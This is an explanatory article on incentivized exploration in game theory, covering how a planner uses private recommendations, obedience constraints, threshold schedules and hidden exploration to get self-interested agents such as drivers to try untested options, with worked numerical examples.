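# Recommending exploration to self-interested agents: incentive-compatible schemes and the limits set by public beliefs

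## Background: the planner, the agents and what each of them knows

Incentivized exploration is a problem in game theory about advising people who are free to ignore the advice. A planner advises a long sequence of agents, each of whom acts once, for their own payoff. Nobody yet knows the payoffs of some actions, and the only way to learn them is to try them. The planner cares about every agent's payoff, so it wants a few agents to try these actions, but each agent would prefer that someone else did.

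Road navigation is the usual example. Suppose most drivers into a city take the main road, and the navigation service has no travel times for a little-known side road. If the side road is quick, thousands of later drivers gain from the discovery, and their gain would far outweigh ten minutes lost by one driver. But the driver now at the junction would lose the ten minutes and get none of that gain. The main road currently looks better, so this driver and the next both take it, and the side road's travel time stays unknown.

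Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, report that the president of Waze, a navigation company, admitted to sending drivers down certain routes precisely because the company had no data on those routes. They point out that Waze has to limit such exploration or it will put drivers off the service. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (2025) proves that routing each driver by present information alone explores too little when drivers strongly suspect a hazard. The resulting travel cost, as a multiple of the lowest achievable one, can grow without limit as the future comes to count for as much as the present. The paper attributes this kind of routing to Waze and Google Maps, which fits poorly with the Waze president's remark, but the theorem applies to the policy regardless of who uses it.

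### The terms of the problem

If the drivers could not refuse, the planner would face a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines. In each round, an algorithm picks one action, sees only that action's payoff, and tries to maximize its total payoff over all rounds. It has to divide its rounds between *exploration*, choosing an action for what it reveals even though another currently looks better, and *exploitation*, using what it has already learned.

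"Looks better" has an exact sense here. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the unknown facts before any evidence comes in, and a *posterior* is what Bayes's rule makes of the prior afterwards. The *myopic choice* is the action with the highest expected payoff on present information, ignoring what it would teach others. *Regret* is the total payoff lost over all rounds compared with a stated benchmark policy. For two actions with average payoffs μ₁ and μ₂, and a benchmark that takes the better one in all T rounds,

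regret = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total payoff collected].

*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), a survey of the field, shows that an algorithm controlling every choice can keep regret to roughly the square root of T. The average loss per round therefore approaches zero. Myopic agents may settle on the worse action for good, and regret then grows in proportion to T.

When several agents act in the same round and each one's payoff depends on what the others do, they play a *Bayesian game*, which is a game whose players are unsure of some fact that affects their payoffs (the *state*) and assign probabilities to its possible values. Drivers play such a game when there are many of them, because a service that sends them all to the same empty road will congest it. The basic model avoids this by having one agent arrive at a time.

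### What happens in a round

Kremer and colleagues study two actions whose payoffs, R₁ and R₂, are fixed but initially unknown. Slivkins lets the payoffs vary from one trial to the next around a fixed average. In both versions, the planner and the agents share a prior.

1. Before anyone arrives, the planner commits to a policy: a rule that turns any record of past rounds into a recommendation, possibly with the help of a random draw.
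2. An agent arrives who knows the prior, the policy and their own place in the line. The agent sees one recommendation, which nobody else sees.
3. The agent takes the recommended action or another one, collects the payoff and leaves.
4. The planner records the action and the payoff.

The planner cannot pay or force anyone, and its only advantage is the record. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, call this one-sided information asymmetry, meaning that the planner knows everything the agent knows and more. This condition is easy to break. For example, a driver who has heard a traffic report on the radio may know something the planner does not, and the planner then cannot be sure that its advice will look sensible to that driver.

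The planner's commitment matters as much as its record. Bergemann and Morris (2019) stress in *Information Design* that the designer fixes the rule for choosing messages before the state is realized. If the designer chose its message after learning the state, the game would be different, because the listener would have to consider why it chose that message.

The planner's task is hardest when agents know their place in the line. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) observe in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* that the classic guarantees hold even for a customer who is certain of being the 113,495th. At the other extreme, an agent who thinks every position equally likely may be the one who explores or one of the many who benefit, and so wants whatever is best for the average agent, which is also what the planner wants. Kremer and colleagues conclude that the planner could then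 do as well as if it gave orders.

### The obedience constraint

Whether an agent will follow a recommendation comes down to one inequality. For every action *a* that the policy sometimes recommends to this agent, and every alternative *b*,

E[payoff of *a* − payoff of *b* | told *a*] ≥ 0.

This is the *obedience constraint*. The agent bases the expectation on the prior, the policy, their place in the line, the recommendation itself, and the assumption that earlier agents followed their recommendations. The agent knows that the advice is not always for their own good, and knows how often the policy explores. The constraint requires that, over all the occasions on which the policy would tell them "take *a*", *a* does at least as well on average as *b*. A policy that satisfies this constraint for every agent in every round is *incentive-compatible*, or BIC (Bayesian incentive-compatible) in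 most of the literature.

The inequality is weak, so an indifferent agent follows the recommendation. Slivkins instead breaks ties in favor of the action that initially looked better, which makes the planner's task slightly harder and changes little else.

With only two actions, it is enough to check that agents will follow a recommendation to take the less promising one. Suppose action 1 looks at least as good as action 2 under the prior. Then the expected advantage of action 2, averaged over both recommendations, is zero or negative. If it is zero or positive for agents told to take action 2, it must be zero or negative for those told to take action 1, so they will obey too.

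The constraint also ensures that agents do not lose, in expectation, by taking part. Multiplying it by the probability of being told *a* and summing over all the actions the policy might recommend shows that an obedient agent expects at least as much as from any one action chosen in advance. A driver sent down the side road may still have a slow trip, and the planner may have known this was likely, but the driver could not have known it from the recommendation. *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016) points out that this guarantee holds when one agent arrives per round but can fail when several agents play a game, where a planner with other aims can leave the group worse off than it would have been without advice.

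### Why a bare recommendation is enough

Actual services send maps, star ratings, reviews and delay warnings, but the planner can achieve just as much by only naming an action. This follows from the *revelation principle*, which Bergemann and Morris explain by noting that every message leads to some action, so one may as well name the message after the action.

Suppose a service tells drivers "accident on the main road" on one day and "roadworks at the bridge" on another, and a driver who received either message would take the side road. The service could replace both messages with "take the side road". The driver would no longer know which problem had occurred, but would still take the side road, because it is the best choice after either message and therefore on any average of the two. Since drivers act as before, the planner collects the same data and can run the next round as before.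 Making this replacement for every action in every round turns any messaging scheme into an incentive-compatible recommendation policy with the same results.

Telling agents more than the name of the recommended action may give some of them a reason to refuse it, but cutting a message down to that name never does. The designer therefore only needs to search through rules that name actions and check the obedience constraints, rather than consider every possible way of informing people.

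Roger Myerson gave the revelation principle its most general one-shot form in 1982, and Françoise Forges showed in 1986 that it holds in games with several stages under Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by deviating alone. For such games, economists often want a stricter standard, such as sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible behaviour even after events that should never have occurred. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, found that the principle can fail under sequential equilibrium. They also proved that it still holds in the model of Kremer and colleagues, who had cited Myerson for it without further argument.

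The argument depends on agents reacting to unexplained advice exactly as Bayes's rule prescribes, and real people may not. Slivkins lists reluctance to follow a recommendation without supporting evidence among the things the model rules out by assumption.

### The prosecutor and the judge

It is still not obvious that an agent who understands the policy could ever agree to explore. The clearest demonstration is a courtroom example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which tests, which witnesses) and must report the outcome truthfully.

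With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With an investigation that settles every case, the judge convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with something in between, an investigation that points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty and also in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent.

Among 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones all produce the incriminating result, as do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The other 40 are cleared. Half of the 60 defendants with the incriminating result are therefore guilty, so a judge who sees that result has an expected gain of ½ · (+1) + ½ · (−1) = 0 from convicting rather than acquitting. The obedience constraint holds with equality, and the judge convicts. The judge thus convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 are innocent and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

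The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes's rule places only one restriction on the posteriors a sender can induce, which is that their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. Here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Each conviction needs a posterior of at least one half, so if the judge convicts in a fraction *x* of cases, guilty defendants make up at least *x*/2 of all cases. Since they make up only 0.3 of all cases, *x* can be at most 0.6.

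The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's scheme. Always acquitting gives a just verdict in 70 cases out of 100. Under the scheme, the judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones, which also makes 70 just verdicts.

### Pooling past outcomes

An exploration scheme pools cases in the same way. The planner's private evidence is the record of what earlier agents tried and what they got. Researchers call whatever the planner knows when it makes a recommendation its *signal*. Slivkins analyzes the smallest version, with two drivers, and the numbers from the prosecutor example fit it exactly.

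Let the main road be good (payoff 1) with probability 0.7 and bad (payoff 0) with probability 0.3. The side road has an expected payoff of 0.5, and neither road's quality says anything about the other's. The first driver takes the main road, since 0.7 beats 0.5, and the planner records what happened. Now the second driver arrives. The planner recommends the side road whenever the main road turned out bad, and also in 3/7 of the cases where it turned out good. A driver who receives that recommendation thinks it as likely as not that the main road is bad. Its expected payoff has dropped to 0.5, level with the side road, and the driver goes. The planner gets its trial with probability 0.6. "The main road is bad" has taken the place of "the defendant is guilty". (If ties go to the main road, as in Slivkins's own treatment, the planner has to shade the 3/7 down a little and gets as close to 0.6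 as it likes.)

If the planner stays silent, the second driver knows only the prior and always takes the main road. If the planner publishes everything, the second driver tries the side road only when the main road was bad, which happens with probability 0.3. When the main road was good, the second driver and everyone after take it, even if the side road is better. Private recommendation doubles the chance that the second driver tries the side road, compared with publishing everything. This is why *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (2024) identifies the publication of all useful traffic information as the source of missed exploration in navigation services.

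The three cases differ in who shares which beliefs. A *public belief* is a probability distribution over the unknown state that all agents and the planner share and know they share. The prior is one example. Under full transparency, everyone updates on the same record, so there is a new public belief after every round and the planner has no private information left to pool. With private recommendations, the planner's posterior can reflect more information than the agents' beliefs do, and exploration has to rely on that difference.

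How much exploration fits depends on how much the planner really knows. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, make this plain with a film that a service can recommend on two successive days. Some numbers for their formula: the film is good with probability 0.5, a good film is worth 1 to a viewer and a bad one 0, and watching costs 0.6 in time, so nobody watches unprompted. Before release the service does some research, which identifies a good film with probability 0.2 and never praises a bad one. In one case out of ten, then, the service knows that the film is good and recommends it to everyone. In the other nine it has learned nothing favourable, and recommends the film anyway to a fraction α of the first day's viewers. Che and Hörner call these unwarranted recommendations spam. A viewer who gets a recommendation cannot tell which kind it is,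 and believes that the film is good with probability

(0.1 + 0.4α) / (0.1 + 0.9α).

This has to reach 0.6 to cover the cost of watching, which it does if α is at most 2/7. The service can therefore enlist up to about 29 per cent of the first day's audience as explorers. It should enlist that many if it gives the second day's audience at least 7/8 of the weight it gives the first. Without the early research, the planner would have no recommendations based on good news to mix with the exploratory ones, so a recommendation would leave the viewer's belief at 0.5 whatever the value of α, and nobody would watch.

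The courtroom comparison holds only up to the second agent. A prosecutor presents evidence from one investigation to one judge, whereas a planner gets its evidence from the agents it has already persuaded, so each agent who follows a recommendation adds to what the planner can credibly say next. Kremer and colleagues remark that their model with two agents is very close to existing work on persuasion, and that the main interest begins with the third agent.

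### Origins

Two groups of economists and computer scientists arrived at the problem at about the same time, and *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) credits both. Kremer, Mansour and Perry, who presented their work at a conference in 2013 and published it in 2014, solved the case of two actions with fixed payoffs. The best policy in that case uses rising thresholds on the first action's payoff to decide which agent explores. Che and Hörner, whose paper had also circulated since 2013, studied a product that a continuous flow of consumers can choose to try. They found that the service should spam very little just after release, then more, and stop if good news takes too long to arrive.

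Mansour, Slivkins and Vasilis Syrgkanis extended the first model to noisy payoffs in 2015. A year later, they and Steven Wu studied Bayesian games. In their model, a group of agents arrives each round, and the planner recommends an action to each member. Each must find it best to obey if the others do. They also introduced the term *explorable* for an action, or a combination of actions, that some incentive-compatible policy recommends with positive probability. Later authors added payments, agents with different tastes, and very large sets of actions.

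The most recent work revisits the assumptions about knowledge. Ramalingam and colleagues drop the shared prior but require agents to be somewhat unsure of their place in line. The 113,495th customer, for example, must be unsure by about 500 places either way. Chakarov and colleagues allow agents to have private information from outside, like the driver with the radio. They show that in some such cases regret grows in proportion to T under every recommendation policy, although a planner who can send other kinds of messages can avoid this.

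## Two actions with fixed payoffs: testing whether exploration is possible and scheduling it

The problem has a complete solution when there are two actions whose payoffs, R₁ and R₂, are unknown at the start but fixed, so one trial of an action reveals its payoff. The two payoffs are independent, with prior means m₁ > m₂. Kremer and colleagues worked out which agent the planner should send to action 2, and under what circumstances.

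### When nobody can be persuaded

Some pairs of actions leave the planner no room at all, so the first thing to check is whether exploration is possible. The planner can get someone to try action 2 only if

Pr(R₁ < m₂) > 0.

In words, there must be some chance that the favourite turns out worse than what people expect of the alternative.

To see why, suppose R₁ can never fall below m₂. The first agent takes action 1, and the planner learns R₁. The second agent doesn't know R₁, but knows that it is at least m₂ and that action 2, which nobody has tried, is worth m₂ on average. A recommendation to take action 2 cannot make it the better bet, because action 1 pays at least m₂ whatever value of R₁ led the planner to send it. The second agent therefore takes action 1, the planner learns nothing new, and the third agent faces the same situation. Slivkins proves this formally by induction over the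 agents. The only exception is an exact tie, R₁ = m₂, which helps the planner only if indifferent agents follow the recommendation.

The test depends mainly on how bad the familiar action might be, and little on the new action's possible rewards. Suppose the main road is always worth between 0.6 and 1, while the side road is worth 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The side road's mean is 0.5, below the main road's minimum, so no recommendation will get a driver to take it. A planner who could give orders would send a driver down it immediately if many more drivers were still to come.

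If the two payoffs are related, R₁ also gives information about R₂, and the condition becomes Pr(E[R₂ | R₁] > R₁) > 0. Slivkins points out that this can fail when the gap between the two payoffs is independent of the first. For example, both routes might cross the same congested bridge, with the side road adding a detour of unknown length. However slow the bridge turns out to be, drivers still expect the side road to take longer.

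When the test is passed, the planner needs private recommendations only if R₁ is above m₂. If R₁ is lower, the planner can publish the result, and the second agent will choose action 2 without a recommendation.

### What an agent stands to gain and lose

Kremer and colleagues illustrate their policy with R₁ uniform between −1 and 5 and R₂ uniform between −5 and 5, so the means are 2 and 0. Under full transparency, the second agent tries action 2 only if R₁ is negative, which has probability 1/6. Otherwise, every agent takes action 1. With probability 0.21, action 2 is better but no agent ever tries it.

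The planner can instead keep R₁ private and recommend action 2 to the second agent whenever R₁ is at most 1. An agent who gets this recommendation knows only that R₁ lies between −1 and 1. The average of R₁ over that range is 0, the same as the mean of action 2, so the agent obeys. This doubles the chance that action 2 is tried, to 1/3.

When the third agent is told to take action 2, it must weigh two possibilities that it cannot tell apart. The second agent may have tried action 2 and found it better than action 1, which makes the recommendation excellent advice. Or nobody may have tried action 2 yet, in which case following the recommendation is against the third agent's interest.

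This weighing can be written down for any agent *t*. Let Iₜ be the set of values of R₁ for which agent *t* is the first to try action 2. Once the planner knows both payoffs, it recommends the better action to everyone who follows, since this gives them the most and also makes its recommendations more attractive. Write E[X; A] for the expected value of X when X counts as zero unless A happens. Agent *t* will obey a recommendation to take action 2 if

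E[R₂ − R₁; R₁ is in an earlier agent's set and R₂ > R₁] ≥ E[R₁ − m₂; R₁ is in Iₜ].

The left side is the *exploitation gain*, what the agent expects to gain from the cases in which the planner already knows that action 2 is better. The right side is the *exploration loss*, what the agent expects to give up by going first. The inequality is the obedience constraint multiplied by the probability that the planner tells the agent to take action 2.

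The left side involves only earlier agents' sets, so the exploitation gain is already fixed when agent *t* arrives. The planner can ask this agent to bear exploration losses up to that amount.

### Why the best policy uses thresholds

The planner should use each agent's whole budget while anything is left to explore. Suppose agent 3 had some budget to spare while agent 4 was due to explore at certain values of R₁. The planner could move a few of those values from agent 4 to agent 3. At these values, agent 3 used to receive R₁ and agent 4 used to receive R₂. After the change, agent 3 receives R₂ and agent 4 receives the larger of the two payoffs, so their combined payoff rises by max(R₂ − R₁, 0). Agent 4 has less exploring to do and is more willing to follow the recommendation, and the other agents are unaffected.

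The planner must still decide which values of R₁ to use the budget on. When R₁ is below m₂, agent 2 explores and loses nothing by doing so. Above m₂, the loss from exploring is R₁ − m₂. Kremer and colleagues prove that the planner should always use the budget on the lowest of these values first.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a policy has Ann explore at a set of high values, H, and Bob, who arrives later, explore at a set of lower values, L. The planner can trim the sets so that both carry the same total exploration loss, then swap them so that Ann explores at L and Bob at H. Exploring at any value in L loses less than exploring at any value in H, so L must be more probable.

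Ann's exploration loss is the same as before, and so is her budget, so she still obeys and expects the same payoff. The agents between Ann and Bob do better. The planner used to know both payoffs when R₁ was in H, and now knows them when R₁ is in L, which happens more often and leaves more room for action 2 to improve on action 1. Bob gains for the same reason, while his own exploration loss has not changed. After Bob, the planner knows both payoffs in either set, as it did before. The exchange raises the total payoff without breaking any obedience constraint, so the original policy was not the best one. (The argument also works if nobody was going to explore at L.)

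An example from Chakarov and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of values matters. R₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and R₂ is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The planner can persuade the second agent by recommending action 2 whenever R₁ is below 0.1 and in a random fraction of the other cases. That fraction can be at most 1/81, which brings the total chance of a trial to 0.11. If the planner instead uses a threshold, recommending action 2 whenever R₁ is at most 0.2, the agent is just willing to obey and the chance of a trial rises to 0.2.

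The best policy is therefore a rising sequence of thresholds, i₂, i₃ and so on, with agent *t* exploring when R₁ lies between the previous agent's threshold and their own. Agent 2 has no earlier trials of action 2 to benefit from, and the first threshold solves

E[R₁ | R₁ ≤ i₂] = m₂.

After that, each threshold follows from the one before:

E[R₁ − m₂; iₜ < R₁ ≤ iₜ₊₁] = E[R₂ − R₁; R₁ ≤ iₜ and R₂ > R₁].

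If agent *t* + 1's budget more than covers all the remaining values, that agent takes them all and exploration is finished.

The planner doesn't need to randomize here because R₁ varies continuously, so it can cut the range exactly where the budget runs out. When R₁ has only two possible values, as with the two roads in the previous section, the planner has to randomize at the higher value, v_H. Slivkins shows that the probability of sending the second agent to action 2 can then come arbitrarily close to (v_H − m₁)/(v_H − m₂), which is again 0.6 for the two roads.

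### The schedule in numbers

In the example with uniform payoffs, both sides of the recursion have simple formulas. If R₁ equals r, the expected improvement from also knowing R₂ is (5 − r)²/20. Averaging this over the values of R₁ up to a threshold *i* gives an exploitation gain of (216 − (5 − *i*)³)/360. The loss from exploring when R₁ is between *i* and a higher threshold *j* is (*j*² − *i*²)/12.

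Agent 2's threshold is 1. Agent 3's budget is therefore (216 − 64)/360 = 0.422, and setting (*j*² − 1)/12 equal to it gives *j* = 2.46. Repeating the calculation produces the full schedule.

| Agent | Is first to try action 2 when R₁ is | Probability | Exploitation gain | Exploration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at most 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | between 1 and 2.46 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | between 2.46 and 3.57 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
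| 5 | between 3.57 and 4.45 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 6 | between 4.45 and 5 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

These figures differ from those published by Kremer and colleagues, who give agent 3 a threshold of 3.23 and assign everything above it to agent 4. The error is in their appendix, which weights the good case by the probability that R₁ is at most 1 but omits the one-half chance that action 2 then proves better. With a threshold of 3.23, agent 3 would lose 0.68 on average by following a recommendation to take action 2, and so would refuse. The error affects only the illustration, and the recursion is correct.

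Only one of these five agents explores, and which one depends on R₁. Before receiving a recommendation, agents 1 to 5 each expect a payoff of 2, the same as with no advice, because the planner uses their entire exploitation gain to offset the expected loss from exploring. Agent 6, whose gain is not fully used, expects 2.17. Everyone from agent 7 on gets the better of the two actions, which is worth 2.6 on average.

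A planner who worries that indifferent agents might not obey can set the thresholds slightly lower. Chakarov and colleagues do this in a second example, where R₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and R₂ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The exact threshold for agent 2 would be 0.8, but they use 0.799, so an agent told to take action 2 expects to gain 0.0005 by obeying. Agent 3's budget then more than covers the remaining values, so the planner knows both payoffs after three agents.

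### When the line is too short

The schedule so far assumes that there are always more agents to come. With a finite number, T, the planner should not explore when R₁ is already so high that too few people remain to benefit. If agent *t* tries action 2 when R₁ = v, that agent expects to lose v − m₂, and each of the T − *t* agents still to come expects to gain E[max(R₂ − v, 0)]. The highest value at which exploring is worthwhile, vₜ, solves

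(T − t) · E[max(R₂ − v, 0)] = v − m₂.

The planner follows the thresholds from the recursion until one of them exceeds vₜ, stops at vₜ instead, and never explores above it. (The cutoff falls as the line gets shorter, since fewer people are left to benefit, although the paper describes it as increasing.)

With T = 100, the uniform example gives a cutoff of about 4.07 at agent 5. This is below agent 5's threshold of 4.45, so agent 5 explores only if R₁ is between 3.57 and 4.07, and agent 6 never has to explore. If R₁ is above 4.07, nobody tries action 2. The probability that R₁ is above 4.07 and action 2 is better is only 0.7 per cent.

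In this example, having to persuade agents rather than order them adds only 0.22 to the total expected loss over 100 agents. Loss is measured against always taking the better action, which would yield 260. Saying nothing loses 60. Publishing every outcome loses 35.1, nearly all of it in cases where action 2 is better but R₁ is positive. The optimal recommendation policy loses 2.94, and a planner who could give orders would still lose 2.72, because that planner also has to find out which action is better.

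Kremer and colleagues also conclude that a planner with money to spend should give all of it to agent 2. Paying agent 2 to explore at more values of R₁ means that everyone who follows benefits from the discovery sooner. In the example, agent 2 would need an expected payment of about 1.31 to explore as widely as under orders. That is a lot to pay for an improvement of 0.22, unless the planner regards the payment as just a transfer between people.

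### Why the number of explorers stays bounded

The thresholds end after a fixed number of agents, however long the line is, because the total exploration loss is fixed and each agent's budget is at least as large as the previous agent's.

Take the policy for an endless line and add up the exploration losses from agent 3 on. Together they cover every value of R₁ above i₂. Agent 2's range contributes nothing, because R₁ averages exactly m₂ there, so the total is E[R₁ − m₂] = m₁ − m₂. Agent 3's budget is

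α = E[R₂ − R₁; R₁ ≤ i₂ and R₂ > R₁],

and later budgets can only be larger, because the planner knows both payoffs in more and more cases. Every agent from the third on, except the last explorer, spends a full budget of at least α. If *t*\* is the last agent who might explore, then (*t*\* − 3) · α < m₁ − m₂, or

t\* < 3 + (m₁ − m₂)/α.

This bound does not depend on T. In the example it is 3 + 2/0.422 = 7.74, so the last explorer is agent 7 at the latest, and is in fact agent 6. The published theorem bounds *t*\* by (m₁ − m₂)/α, which is 4.74 here and cannot be right. The sum in its proof starts with agent 3, so it counts explorers after the second agent rather than places in the line. The proof also does not account for the fact that the last explorer may not use the whole budget.

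Because the number of explorers is bounded, so is the total loss. Under the obedience constraint, each agent expects a payoff of at least m₁, so its average shortfall from the better action is at most E[max(R₂ − R₁, 0)]. No agent after *t*\* loses anything. The total loss is therefore at most *t*\* · E[max(R₂ − R₁, 0)] for any T, and the average loss per agent falls in proportion to 1/T. In the example, the bound is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6.

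Kremer and colleagues reach the same 1/T rate with a different bound, (m₁ − m₂)²/α, on the loss relative to a planner who gives orders. Their bound is too small in some cases, but this doesn't affect the rate. For example, if R₁ is uniform between −1 and 1.2 and R₂ is uniform between −5 and 5, the bound is 0.009, but the policy loses 0.069 in a long line of agents.

α links the bound to the test at the start. If R₁ hardly ever falls below m₂, then α is small and the bound on the number of explorers is large. But the bound can be very pessimistic. If the bottom of R₁'s range in the example rises from −1 to −0.1, the chance of R₁ falling below m₂ drops from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 50, and agent 2 explores with a probability of only 0.04. The bound would then permit explorers as late as agent 52, but the recursion finishes at agent 10. Each trial of action 2 enlarges the next agent's budget, so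 the probability of exploring grows quickly even when it starts small.

These results depend on one trial revealing a payoff exactly. In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015), Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis describe the 2014 paper's result for noisy payoffs as preliminary. Kremer and colleagues find that thresholds remain optimal even when agents know only roughly when they arrive.

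### More than two actions

With a third action, the planner also has to decide what to explore first and make sure it never needs the same agent for two experiments. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, found the best policy for any number of actions under fairly strict assumptions. Payoffs are fixed and independent, the action that looks best at first is worth −1, 0 or 1, and every other action is worth −1 or 1.

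If the first action is worth 1, no other action can beat it. If it is worth −1, agents are happy to try another. The hard case is when the first action is worth 0 and all the others have negative means, because each agent would then rather take the safe 0 than help look for a 1.

For example, suppose action 1 is worth −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Action 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.3 and action 3 with probability 0.2, and each is worth −1 otherwise, so their means are −0.4 and −0.6. When action 1 is worth −1, which has probability 0.2, agent 2 gains 0.6 on average by switching to action 2. This gives a budget of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. When action 1 is worth 0, agent 2 loses 0.4 on average by exploring, so the planner can have agent 2 do it with probability 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. That leaves 0.2 of the 0.5 probability that action 1 is worth 0, which agent 3's budget covers. The same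 calculation for action 3 gives exploration probabilities of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.13 for agents 3, 4 and 5.

Agent 3 is a candidate to explore both action 2 and action 3. If the planner drew the two explorers separately, it would pick agent 3 for both about 11 per cent of the time, and one of the actions would have to wait. Cohen and Mansour avoid this by making a single random draw between 0 and 1 at the start and using it to choose the explorer of every action. Here a draw up to 0.6 assigns action 2 to agent 2, and a higher one assigns it to agent 3. A draw up to 0.27 assigns action 3 to agent 3, one between 0.27 and 0.62 assigns it to agent 4, and a higher one assigns it to agent 5. For every draw, different agents explore the two actions, and action 2 is explored first.

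They prove that this holds in general. The policy finishes with each action before starting on one with a lower mean, and no incentive-compatible policy completes the exploration sooner. It also gives the highest total payoff if the line is long enough (nine agents in this example). For shorter lines, they add a stopping rule that serves the same purpose as vₜ. Another version lets action 1 take any value between −1 and 1 and uses thresholds again, with a separate sequence for each of the other actions.

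The proof relies heavily on the restriction to −1 and 1. An agent told to take action 3 might prefer action 1 or action 2. Under Cohen and Mansour's assumptions, the planner recommends an untried action 3 only after action 2 has turned out to be worth −1, the lowest possible payoff, so the agent has no reason to prefer action 2. If action 2 could be worth anything between −1 and 1, even a mediocre payoff from it might exceed what the agent expects from an untried action 3. Checking each recommendation against action 1 would no longer be enough, and the planner would have to choose its explorers differently. Cohen and Mansour leave that case open, along with noisy payoffs and agents who know something about the past.

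## Noisy payoffs: hiding repeated trials among good recommendations

In the previous section's schedules, one trial reveals everything about an action. Most real payoffs are noisier. A side road that is usually quick may be slow on the day the first driver tries it. Suppose 60 per cent of trips are quick on one road and 50 per cent on another. After 100 trips on each, the worse road still has the better record about 7 per cent of the time.

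The planner therefore needs many agents to try the less promising action and must decide when they should do so. Slivkins shows that even a planner who can give orders must adjust the schedule to the results to keep regret to about √T, for example by dropping an action once the evidence is clearly against it. A schedule fixed in advance leads to regret of about T^(2/3). With a million agents, regret would be about 1,000 under the adjusted schedule and 10,000 under the fixed one, ignoring constants and logarithms. The noisy-payoff scheme of Kremer and colleagues has the T^(2/3) rate because its exploration schedule does not respond to results.

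### Hiding one explorer in each block

In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis replace the thresholds with a simpler device, *hidden exploration*. Suppose the planner wants at least *k* trials of each of two actions, and action 1 is the favourite.

1. The planner recommends action 1 to the first K agents and records their payoffs.
2. It works out which action now has the higher expected payoff. This is the *current best*. If the two actions are independent, action 2 is still worth its prior mean, so it becomes the current best only if action 1 has done badly.
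3. It divides the next agents into *k* blocks of L agents each.
4. In each block, it picks one position at random and recommends action 2 to the agent in that position. Everyone else in the block gets the current best.

An agent told to take action 2 cannot tell whether the whole block is getting that advice because action 1 has done badly, or whether they were randomly chosen as the explorer. The explorer's position in the block has to be random because, if the explorer always came first, that agent would know their role and refuse.

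The planner also keeps the same current best until all *k* blocks are over. What explorers learn about action 2 doesn't affect recommendations before then, so an agent in the last block faces the same calculation as an agent in the first, and the blocks never need to get longer.

### How long a block must be

As before, μ₁ and μ₂ are the actions' average payoffs, and m₁ and m₂ are their prior means. Let X be the expected value of μ₂ − μ₁ given the K payoffs the planner has recorded. Before anyone knows these payoffs, the expected value of X is m₂ − m₁, which is negative.

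There are two ways to be told to take action 2. Either X is positive and the whole block gets this recommendation, or X is zero or negative and the agent is the explorer, which has probability 1/L. The obedience constraint, multiplied by the probability of the recommendation, is therefore

E[X; X > 0] + (1/L) · E[X; X ≤ 0] ≥ 0.

The two expectations add up to m₂ − m₁. Using this to eliminate the second one gives

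L ≥ 1 + (m₁ − m₂) / E[X; X > 0].

The block must be long if action 2 looks much worse at the start, or if the planner's data will rarely make it look better.

In one example, every trip is either quick (payoff 1) or slow (payoff 0). The main road's share of quick trips, μ₁, lies between 0 and 1 with density 2μ₁, so its mean is 2/3. The side road's share is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean is 1/2. The planner sends the first seven drivers down the main road. If *z* of them have a quick trip, the main road's expected payoff becomes (*z* + 2)/10 by Bayes's rule.

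| Quick trips out of seven | Probability | Main road's expected payoff | Side road's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/36 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2/36 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3/36 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 or more | 30/36 | 0.5 or more | None |

Here E[X; X > 0] = (0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1)/36 = 1/36, and the gap between the prior means is 1/6, so L must be at least 1 + 6 = 7. With blocks of seven, when a driver is told to take the side road, there is a 7/12 chance that the main road has done badly and a 5/12 chance that the driver is an explorer who would have done better to stay on it. The expected gain and loss cancel. Two trials of the side road take 21 drivers, an initial seven and then two blocks of seven.

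More data about the main road shortens the blocks slightly. After 12 trips, blocks of six are enough, and a planner who knew μ₁ exactly would still need blocks of five. Block length depends far more on how strongly agents favour the main road. Suppose μ₁ has a normal prior and the planner has learned it exactly. If the side road's prior mean is one standard deviation below the main road's, blocks need about 13 agents. At two standard deviations they need about 240, at three about 7,900 and at four about 560,000.

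### Which priors allow it

Hidden exploration can work only if action 2 has a positive probability of looking better after some finite number of trials of action 1. This is the test from the previous section, with the planner's estimate of action 1 in place of its exact payoff. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis prove that, with two actions, every policy needs this condition if agents must strictly prefer the recommended action.

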